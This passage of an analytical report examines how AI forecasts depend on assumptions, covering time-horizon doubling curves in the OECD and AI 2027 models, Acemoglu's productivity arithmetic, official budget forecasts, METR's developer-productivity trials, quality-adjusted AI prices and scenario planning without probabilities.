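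They don't say how many doublings the scenario needs, but 20 doublings reproduce all four dates, given their doubling time of seven months and a start in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The table uses these values and also includes the 30% lengthening from their scenario of slower progress, which they did not extend this far.

| Each doubling takes | r | Horizon reaches one month | 20 doublings completed | Horizon becomes infinite |
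|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less time | 0.7 | Mid-2027 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 10% less time | 0.9 | July 2029 | September 2030 | June 2031 |
| 3% less time | 0.97 | January 2031 | June 2034 | January 2045 |
| The same time | 1 | November 2031 | April 2037 | Never |
| 30% more time | 1.3 | 2056 | 2393 | Never |

If each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before, the second is only about six days shorter than the first, a difference too small to detect in METR's data. But over 20 doublings, the shrinkage brings the date of the last one forward by almost three years.

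If each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, the date depends almost entirely on the curve. Four doublings would take us into 2027, and infinitely many would be complete by that July. The forecast would therefore be 2027 whether the scenario required AI systems to do tasks that take seven hours or a thousand years.

Twenty doublings of GPT-5's 26-minute horizon give about 227 years of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues don't extend their charts past one month because they assume that time horizons stop being a useful measure there. The horizon reaches one month in fewer than 11 doublings, even though their month includes nights and weekends. Almost half of the doublings behind the four dates therefore lie beyond the range where the OECD trusts the measure. If an assessor stopped at one month, the dates from 30% shrinkage to constant doublings would span about four years instead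 of ten.

The forecast also depends on the first doubling time, which differs between kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues list 2.5 months for science questions and 20 months for self-driving cars. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 25 months for science questions and after almost 17 years for driving.

### Can measurements tell the curves apart?

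We can compare these curves with what METR has measured since. The next table shows the 80% time horizon that each curve gives, starting from 26 minutes in August 2025.

| Each doubling takes | February 2026 | October 2026 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less time | 46 minutes | 2.6 hours | Infinite |
| 10% less time | 47 minutes | 1.9 hours | 17 hours |
| 3% less time | 47 minutes | 1.8 hours | 10 hours |
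| The same time | 47 minutes | 1.7 hours | 8 hours |
| 30% more time | 48 minutes | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |

METR's 80% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was a little over an hour. This is higher than any of the five curves, but it doesn't show which curve is right, because the curves had hardly begun to separate by then.

METR's measurement for February 2026 is weak evidence that progress was faster than the OECD assumed. The curves start at an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which came from METR's older task suite. The new suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the 80% horizon rose by the same percentage, the curves should start at about 40 minutes and would give about 73 minutes for February 2026, close to what METR measured.

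The change of suite also explains an odd figure in the OECD paper. The text gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 217 minutes, but a table in the same annex lists 137 minutes as the longest for software engineering. METR's newer estimate is 214 minutes, 55% higher than its earlier one, which was therefore about 138 minutes. The 217 is probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. The 26-minute figure therefore goes with the 137-minute estimate, not the 214-minute one.

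The curve with 10% shrinkage does not reach twice the horizon of the constant curve until early 2028. METR found that its choice of fitted curve could by itself double recent 80% horizons, so measurements may not distinguish the two forecast curves before then. Yet the dates these forecasts give for the OECD's fastest scenario are more than six years apart.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The best-known dispute about such a curve concerns *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with several numerical appendices. One of them, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company could also run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer using 5% of its computing budget.

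The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for such a system. The table gives the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets. All lengths are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
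| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

The simulation drew values from these ranges many times. It then added time for making the system fast and cheap, subtracted a little because companies have better models than they release, and sped up progress as AI began to help with research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039 and Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2033.

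The formula shows how much the curve contributed. Lifland's threshold is about 16 doublings above 15 minutes and Jurkovic's is about 10. Without the adjustments, the middle values give these dates:

| Threshold | Constant doublings | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Lifland, 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The two forecasters disagreed 80-fold about the necessary horizon. This disagreement moves the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if it shrinks.

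The probabilities for the three curves matter just as much. If Lifland had used only his middle values, his median would have been April 2031, because he gave the early date a 45% chance. If he had given it 55%, the median would have been April 2028. In the real simulation the other inputs vary, so the median would move more gradually, but a ten-point change in an intuitive probability could still move it a long way.

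### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the code for *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Lifland and Jurkovic had described their superexponential curve only in words, so he worked out the equation. In the notation used here, the time horizon after t months is:

H₀ × (1 − (1 − r)t/D)^(ln 2 / ln r)

With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the formula becomes H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.6, where H₀ is the starting horizon and t is in months. The bracket reaches zero at 45 months, ten times the first doubling time, so the horizon becomes infinite whatever the value of H₀. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, which is past the 45-month point, the formula gave a complex number.

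The current horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast under this curve. If AI systems had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, they would need 36 more doublings. These would take more than 13 years at a constant pace, but if each doubling took less time than the last, they would delay reaching Lifland's threshold by only eight months.

titotal reports that a Reddit user tried the 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median was able to move because more than half of the runs used one of the other two curves.

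In a reply now on his and Jurkovic's page, Lifland argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, since the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. That is a fair objection to the test, but the original model did not make this adjustment, so a user who changed one input had to know to change the other by hand.

### The evidence for shrinking doublings

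titotal accepts that a formula can be useful for a few years even if it later gives nonsense. His main objection is that the model had little empirical support. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that METR's doubling time had been 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months since 2019, but they noted that the faster figure came from few data points. A recent speed-up would also fit a single switch to a faster constant pace.

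They also argued that making a task longer adds fewer new skills when the task is already long. They thought going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard for AI as going from an hour to a week. Each step takes roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the 10% figure matches this intuition. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes help at every stage of a task, so a system that can do a hundred-year task needs little more to do a five-hundred-year one. titotal doubts this because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither Lifland nor titotal has measured the difficulty.

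A third argument is that AI will eventually be better than humans at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential at some point. The original appendix treated this argument cautiously, because people also fail more often at longer tasks, but Lifland relied on it more heavily in the AXRP interview. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't determine whether growth becomes superexponential in 2027 or 2050. Lifland acknowledged that the shape of the curve is very hard to set. He expected that, if his theory is true, success rates would start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but he said this did not seem to be happening yet.

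One of the appendix's original arguments for acceleration was that companies now release models sooner after training them. This weakens the case for acceleration, because if the delay has shrunk, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

To see whether the data could settle the matter, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable values and both fitted closely. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, none of which he endorses:

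| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doublings at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
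| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was still forecasting the full automation of coding as a future event, so the curve with 20% shrinkage has probably already proved wrong. The other curves remain possible.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. With so few data points, a moderate mismatch may well be noise. But once titotal included the speed-ups from AI research, the middle superexponential curve did not match the historical data at all. He also ran the speed-up formula backwards, which implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

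### A test that could not fail

Lifland preferred the second method, which relies less on the superexponential curve. It starts with the date when AI systems reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best humans. It then adds time for further steps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that date by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. They assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0 and found that changing this ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. titotal pointed out that every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, so the curve was bound to reach that score, whereas with a ceiling of 1.4 it never would. When he let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that scores had almost peaked, which he did not believe either.

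The simulation used ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, not the fitted date. Lifland said only that the fit had "informed" these ranges. The appendix listed the ranges, but a reader who saw the fitted curve could easily have assumed that it produced the result.

### What the mathematics adds

Lifland replied to titotal on behalf of himself and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. They admitted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland also argued that a flawed model is worth publishing because it shows where the estimates come from and lets others criticise them.

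The dispute supports him on this point, since a forecast in words alone would have hidden how little the current time horizon mattered. Readers could also remove an assumption they disliked. *The practical value of flawed models* describes experimenting with the code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, because that assumption looked suspicious.

The blogger Dynomight asked how much the mathematics adds to the intuitions that go into it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland whether a forecast based on different intuitions would be just as legitimate if it fitted the past equally well and gave an infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland called this "an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting". In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

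The 10% did not come from the mathematics, but the mathematics shows that it matters far more than the 15 minutes, which few people would have guessed. Mathematics can also change people's intuitions, for better or worse. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces its authors' forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything human experts can. Lifland moved his median from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. In July 2025 he moved it later, from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Errors in the model had therefore affected a judgement that was supposed to be a check on it.

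An explicit model also helps only if readers see its actual output. *AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons with a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve did not come from the model and was "meant to give a rough sense" of it. Two people associated with the project had publicly compared new AI results with that curve, but even a good match would not have been evidence for the forecast.

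### What the authors changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after feedback from another reader. His median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of his 80% range moved from 2039 to 2052. The largest change, 13 months, came from better accounting for diminishing returns, since each further improvement takes more effort as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Replacing the fixed 10% with a range added only one month, but this varied only the rate at which doubling times shrink. The choice of curve, between shrinking and constant doubling times, makes a much larger difference.

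In December 2025 the authors reported a mistake in the code for the second method. The method assumed that AI would speed up research gradually, from 1.1 times the human pace to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error had moved Lifland's median by about nine months.

The same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The main reason was again a smaller speed-up from AI research before that point. But Lifland told AXRP that he now gives the superexponential curve 90%, up from 45%, with a wide range for the rate of shrinkage. He chose the rate by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what that implied for the result. He also gave some weight to past data.

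In the new model, each successive doubling of the horizon requires less progress in computing power and algorithms, rather than less calendar time. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after a fixed amount of this progress, which takes longer if investment slows. The date is no longer fixed, but it still depends on r. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasts had moved slightly earlier again by August 2026.

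### How the forecast did

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative measures of AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. In a comment on the grading, the project said the result was arguably too harsh on one measure, the speed-up that AI gives researchers. The project had overestimated that speed-up when it published AI 2027, so later progress looked smaller than it was.

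The grade tests the forecast's pace much better than its curve. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last can match the slower pace of 2025 by lengthening the first doubling from 4.5 months to 6.9, which moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite from December 2028 to December 2030. A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time can also match that pace by lengthening it by the same amount.

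Many readers also misunderstood which forecast the title referred to. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed a predicted catastrophe. The AI Futures Project answered that it had never been confident of 2027, and that some articles had compared its old most likely year with new median dates. The median can be much later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In the first time-horizon model, Lifland's most likely year was 2026, while his median was August 2027.

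The AI 2027 team admitted that the mistake was understandable, because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing, but by publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but far more people will have seen the title.

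### Changing the curve before the inputs

Forecasters usually test a model by varying its inputs, but that would have missed the most important assumption here, which is that the doubling time stays constant. At a constant pace, the OECD's 20 doublings end in April 2037. Doubling the starting horizon brings that date forward by seven months, and shortening the doubling time from seven months to six brings it forward by 20 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves forward by six and a half years.

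A test of how much the choice of curve matters has to include curves that could overturn the forecast. Every RE-Bench ceiling that Lifland and Jurkovic tried guaranteed success, so the small differences between the resulting forecasts showed very little. At a minimum, an assessment body could run a time-horizon model with constant, shrinking and lengthening doubling times, and with growth that levels off. It should also run each version backwards and compare the results with what happened.

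If all the curves give similar dates, the body can publish one number with a range. If they don't, it should state each number and the assumption it depends on in the same sentence. For the OECD's fastest scenario, that might read, "about 2037 if doublings keep taking seven months, or about 2030 if each takes 10% less time than the last, and current measurements are consistent with both." An official who finds the 10% implausible can then ignore the 2030 date without rejecting the rest of the analysis.

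## Are the impacts of AI harder to quantify than its capabilities?

A forecast of AI's capabilities predicts what AI systems will be able to do, while a forecast of its impacts predicts what they will change, such as economic output, employment or the number of successful cyberattacks. People who forecast impacts need a view on capabilities, but they also have to predict how many people will use AI, how well they will use it and how everyone else will respond. Tests of AI systems cannot measure these last three factors.

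### From capability to impact

Take an invented example. AI systems could help with 40% of the work that accountancy firms do. Half of the firms buy them, the staff use them for half of the work they could help with, and this cuts the time for that work by 30%. The industry then saves 3% of its working time:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03

The 40% and the 30% depend largely on what AI can do. The other two numbers depend on prices, regulation, habits and management.

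A forecaster who multiplies four uncertain numbers also multiplies their errors. Suppose each true value could be half or double her estimate. The saving would be 48% if all four were double and 0.19% if all four were half, a 256-fold range. Independent errors would tend to partly cancel, so the typical miss would be a factor of about four (2^√4), or a range of 0.75% to 12%. But these errors probably aren't independent, because better AI systems would help with more work, save more time and attract more buyers. The real uncertainty therefore lies somewhere between the two ranges.

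A forecaster who knew exactly how much time AI saves might still not know whether employment will rise or fall. Suppose wages are the firms' only cost and they cut their prices by the full 3%. If each 1% price cut raises demand by 0.5%, they sell 1.5% more and need about 1.5% fewer hours of work. If it raises demand by 2%, they sell 6% more and need about 3% more hours. The direction of change is rarely in doubt for capabilities, since hardly anyone expects AI systems to be worse at programming in 2028 than they are now.

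Harms are also hard to forecast from capabilities. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps criminals exploit them and companies repair them, and AISI's measurements of cyber capability don't show who will benefit more.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such a chain comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who circulated it in April 2024. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on a result called Hulten's theorem:

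Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If tasks that make up 10% of all costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less.

Acemoglu took his inputs from existing studies. Tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy were exposed to AI, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of the economy. AI would reduce labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Because labour accounts for a little over half of their total cost, the total saving would be 14.4%:

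0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

His answer was therefore a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The abstract of the April draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%. MIT's Sloan business school puts the corresponding increase in gross domestic product (GDP) at about 1% and contrasts it with Goldman Sachs's prediction of a 7% increase in global GDP over ten years.

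Two of the inputs are easy to question. Acemoglu took the 23% from research on computer vision and applied it to AI in general. The 27% is the average of two experiments, which found savings of about 40% on writing tasks and about 14% in customer support. The next table uses each of these results in place of the average. It also shows what happens if half of the exposed tasks become profitable, which is possible if AI keeps getting cheaper for a given quality.

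| Exposed tasks that become profitable | Saving in labour costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 14% | 0.34% |
| 23% | 27% (Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.66% |
| 23% | 40% | 0.98% |
| 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 2.1% |

The highest answer is about six times the lowest, even though the 19.9% is the same throughout the table. Acemoglu thought his estimate was, if anything, too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expected smaller savings on tasks where the right decision depends on context, and allowing for this reduced his estimate to less than 0.53%.

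His calculation is now mainly of historical interest because the experiments behind it tested AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Using his framework with newer studies and a wider range of occupations, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035. That is more than twice his figure but well within the range in the table. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates come from the same formula.

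### What the multiplication leaves out

If AI affected every task in the economy and Acemoglu's cost saving stayed the same, the formula would give a gain of 14.4% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year, so no share of tasks can produce explosive growth in the formula. The formula covers only existing tasks that become cheaper, and Acemoglu's critics object that this leaves out the most important channels, such as faster scientific research. It also relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation that works best for small changes, so it suits a world in which AI has modest effects.

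*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a model that includes some of the missing channels. One part of the model calculates how AI improves with more computing power and better algorithms, and a second calculates how many tasks it can then automate. The third models economic growth, with people choosing how much to invest. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power, which allows further automation. The model also includes adjustment costs, which slow this process.

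A simple sum shows why such a loop makes the answer so uncertain. It is much cruder than Epoch AI's equations. Suppose AI raises output by 1%, and reinvesting the proceeds adds a fraction f of that gain, then f of the new gain, and so on. The total is:

1% × (1 + f + f² + ...) = 1% / (1 − f)

If f is 0.5, the total gain is 2%. If f is 0.9, it is 10%, and if f is 1 or more, the gain has no limit. An economist who could measure f only to within a few tenths might not be able to tell whether AI will have a small effect or transform the economy.

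Epoch AI offers the model as a "sandbox" in which users choose the parameters and policies, so its results are projections based on those choices. This is an appropriate way to publish a model with such a sensitive loop, but readers could easily mistake a screenshot of one dramatic run for a forecast.

Acemoglu's formula and a model like this disagree because they differ in structure, so better data on cost savings would not settle the disagreement. As with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an assessor would do better to report both results, and the channels each includes, than to average them.

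### Official budget forecasts

Budget forecasters have to put a number on AI's impact because governments need to estimate future tax revenue. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to the think tank AEI. Over ten years, this adds up to an economy 1% larger in 2036 than it would have been without AI, which is the figure Fortune (2026) reports from the same forecast.

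CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, and AI accounts for only a small part of it. CBO says it includes AI because more businesses are adopting it. In its January outlook, CBO (2026) lists generative AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, while lower immigration and other factors hold growth back.

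The United Kingdom's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes a larger effect. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth "by the medium term", but the OBR calls the scale and timing of any effect "highly uncertain". It gives a central figure anyway because the law requires it to judge whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets, which means producing "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes".

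The OBR estimates that if productivity growth were 0.5 points lower than forecast, borrowing could be about £40 billion higher by 2030–31. If the effect is proportional, losing the whole 0.2-point boost from AI would increase borrowing by up to £16 billion, though probably by less, because the boost builds up gradually. The government is on course to meet its main target, a current budget surplus in 2029–30, by only £15 billion. This comparison is rough, since the years and measures differ slightly, and it doesn't prove that the government would miss its target without AI. But the sum that depends on an uncertain estimate of AI's impact could be about as large as the government's margin.

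By contrast, the OBR made no explicit adjustment for the Employment Rights Act 2025. It thinks the Act will probably reduce the economy's potential output, but that the size of the effect is "too uncertain". Leaving an effect out of a numerical forecast amounts to setting it at zero, which the OBR itself thinks is probably too optimistic. A small negative number would have matched its opinion better, although it would have been harder to defend in detail.

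Official figures for AI are also small partly because budget forecasts cover short periods. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 points to annual productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period, but the October forecast ends in 2031–32. Someone who quotes only the 0.2 figure may therefore suggest that the OBR expects little from AI in the long run.

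The OBR publishes its forecasts of growth and borrowing with fan charts, which show the probability of better and worse outcomes. The charts assume that future forecast errors will resemble past ones, and the OBR warns that this may not hold. Past errors include nothing like an AI boom, so the charts are a poor guide to its probability. For productivity, the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) sets out alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. These show what different growth rates would mean, without assuming that future errors will resemble past ones.

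### METR's vanishing control group

Forecasting AI's impact on the economy would be easier if we knew its impact today, but that is also hard to measure. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, notes that the programmers thought it had made them faster.

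METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

When METR (2026) published these results in February, it called them an "unreliable signal" of AI's current effect. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

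Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to one hour and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves her 18% of her time. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of zero.

METR concluded that AI probably helped these programmers more than its figures suggested, but that the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers and estimated a 20% speed-up. The reanalysis used values chosen to favour a large effect, and warned against taking the result as a best guess.

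The raw 18% figure still spread. Bowley describes posts that presented it as METR's new finding, without the warning or the 4% figure for new programmers. METR stated the problem near the top of its article, so better wording might not have prevented this. Researchers who expect people to quote a single line could still put the direction of the error in the same sentence as the number, for example "at least 4% to 18% faster, though the data are too noisy to rule out a slowdown".

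Even accurate completion times would not measure the value of the work. Some programmers told METR that they now chose tasks that suited AI. If AI lets a programmer finish a 20-hour task in two hours, but she would otherwise have skipped it, the gain may be worth much less than 18 hours of her time. Others said that the quality of their code or the amount of testing changed. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and the value of the work produced separately in a May survey. It also warned that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, so the answers are no substitute for a trial.

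METR can test a new AI system whenever the developer allows it. But to measure how much AI adds to people's work, METR has to compare people who use AI with people who work without it, and fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

### The price of AI

Price statistics can miss improvements in AI models, even though prices look easier to measure because AI companies publish what they charge per token. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following the same products from month to month. If a better model arrives at the same price as an older one, and neither price changes afterwards, this method records no change, although buyers now get more for their money.

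Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates each model's capability from its scores on 64 benchmarks to calculate how the price of a given level of capability has changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by 7% a year under the agencies' method and by about 40% a year when adjusted for quality, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

Zhu measures these changes in natural logarithms, which can be added together:

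Change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − value of the gain in capability

−0.51 = 0.07 − 0.58

A change of −0.51 on this scale is a fall of 40%. The average price on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline comes from the estimated gain in capability. Any fault in the benchmarks therefore carries over into the price index.

Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones gave suspicious results, possibly because some models had trained on the test questions. Removing the six didn't change the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall in price from 40% to 29% a year, with an interval from a 55% fall to a 19% rise. Ranking two models only requires knowing which is better, but a price index also depends on how much better it is. AI developers can therefore have a reliable leaderboard that is still too imprecise for economists to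 measure price changes with.

The first version of the paper made the bolder claim that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens per problem, so this could happen even while tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls by 40% and the number of tokens doubles, a task costs 20% more (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). Zhu withdrew the claim in a revised version. The only data on tokens per task came from July and August 2026, so they couldn't show how token use had changed. Every estimate of the price per task was compatible with either a rise or a fall.

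The revision also lowered the main estimate. The first version included August 2026, the only month with prices from a different source, and gave a fall of about 52% a year. Zhu dropped that month after seeing its effect, discloses this in the paper, and reports the result with and without that month.

The data from all ten benchmarks support a gap between the two price indices, though its size is uncertain. Without the six suspicious benchmarks, the best estimate still shows a gap, but it could be due to chance. The price per task is the one that matters most to a company deciding whether to replace an employee's work with AI, but whether it is rising or falling is unknown. Summarizing these findings as "AI is getting cheaper" would hide the differences between them.

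### When a bound is enough

Impacts are harder to quantify than capabilities, but a forecaster who can't predict an impact may still know enough to put a limit on it. Suppose she accepts Acemoglu's estimate that AI will affect tasks making up 4.6% of the economy, but doesn't know how much it will save on them. Even if AI did those tasks for nothing, total costs would fall by only 4.6%, which would raise productivity by just under 5%.

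That upper bound depends on the 4.6% figure and on the assumption that AI affects productivity in no other way. Faster research or the investment loop in Epoch AI's model could push the effect above the bound. The forecaster would have to state both assumptions along with the number, and a reader who expects AI to transform science would be right to ignore the bound.

A lower bound can be more dependable, because it can rest on effects already observed. METR had good reason to think that its second trial underestimated the benefits of AI. The trial's intervals were too wide to establish even a small speed-up, but a larger trial with the same bias could have shown that AI saved programmers at least, say, 10% of their time, even if it left out the people who refuse to work without AI.

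For some decisions, a deliberately pessimistic value is as useful as a bound. A finance minister who wants to know whether her plans depend on AI can ask for the budget forecast with the 0.2 points set to zero. If she would still meet her target, she doesn't need to know how much AI will add to growth. If she would miss it, she can decide whether to keep a larger reserve without waiting for the OBR to defend a more precise estimate.

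## What goes wrong when scenarios are published without probabilities?

A finance minister who tests her plans with AI's contribution to growth set to zero is using a very simple scenario. Scenario planners usually write three or four scenarios and ask how a plan would fare in each. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 report by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes for the American research organisation RAND, gives the oil company Shell as an example. Shell's managers had thought through a collapse in oil prices before one came in the early 1980s, so they responded faster. They could work out what to do in a collapse without considering one likely.

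Scenarios used in this way need no probabilities, which makes them attractive when experts disagree about the odds. But many people read a scenario report to find out what will probably happen, and scenarios without probabilities can easily mislead them.

### How robust decision making works

Lempert, Popper and Bankes saw two weaknesses in ordinary scenario planning. Three or four stories leave out most possible futures, and planners have no systematic way to use them to compare policies. They propose instead robust decision making, in which a computer compares policies across hundreds to millions of futures. A robust strategy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of these futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

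The analysts first ask the people involved what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are unsure about. They build a model that links actions to results and run each proposed strategy through it under many combinations of assumptions. Then they find the futures in which a strategy fails and work out what those futures have in common. An agency might learn, for example, that its plan for AI fails only if capabilities grow quickly and it cannot hire enough specialists. It can then change the plan, often by adding actions to take only if certain warning signs appear. The analysts test the new plan in the same way and repeat the process until the agency can accept the remaining failures.

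In their own demonstration, on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, Lempert, Popper and Bankes rejected several strategies before finding a promising one. This strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policies every year to reach them, within a cost limit. They then had colleagues invent surprises and tested the strategy against those too.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) introduce probabilities last, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before it made sense to abandon the robust strategy. A decision-maker can compare that threshold with her own judgment, so the experts don't have to agree on a figure.

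The method still depends on judgement, because analysts choose the model, the range of assumptions and the strategies to compare. A strategy can look robust only because the analysts never tested it against a future in which it fails. The RE-Bench ceilings behind *AI 2027* have the same problem. Lempert and colleagues want reviewers to ask which plausible models and values the analysts left out. They also accept that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when science can set firm limits on a problem, or when there are few ways to hedge.

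### A safeguard that costs 10

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, but only if AI progress accelerates. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of acceleration is above 10%.

If credible estimates run from 15% to 60%, the government should buy the safeguard, and a more exact number would not change its decision. If they run from 2% to 40%, the right decision depends on where in that range the probability lies. At 2%, the safeguard costs five times the loss it can be expected to prevent, and at 40% it can be expected to prevent a loss four times its cost. If a report describes acceleration vividly but gives no probability, the government cannot tell which of these two situations it is in.

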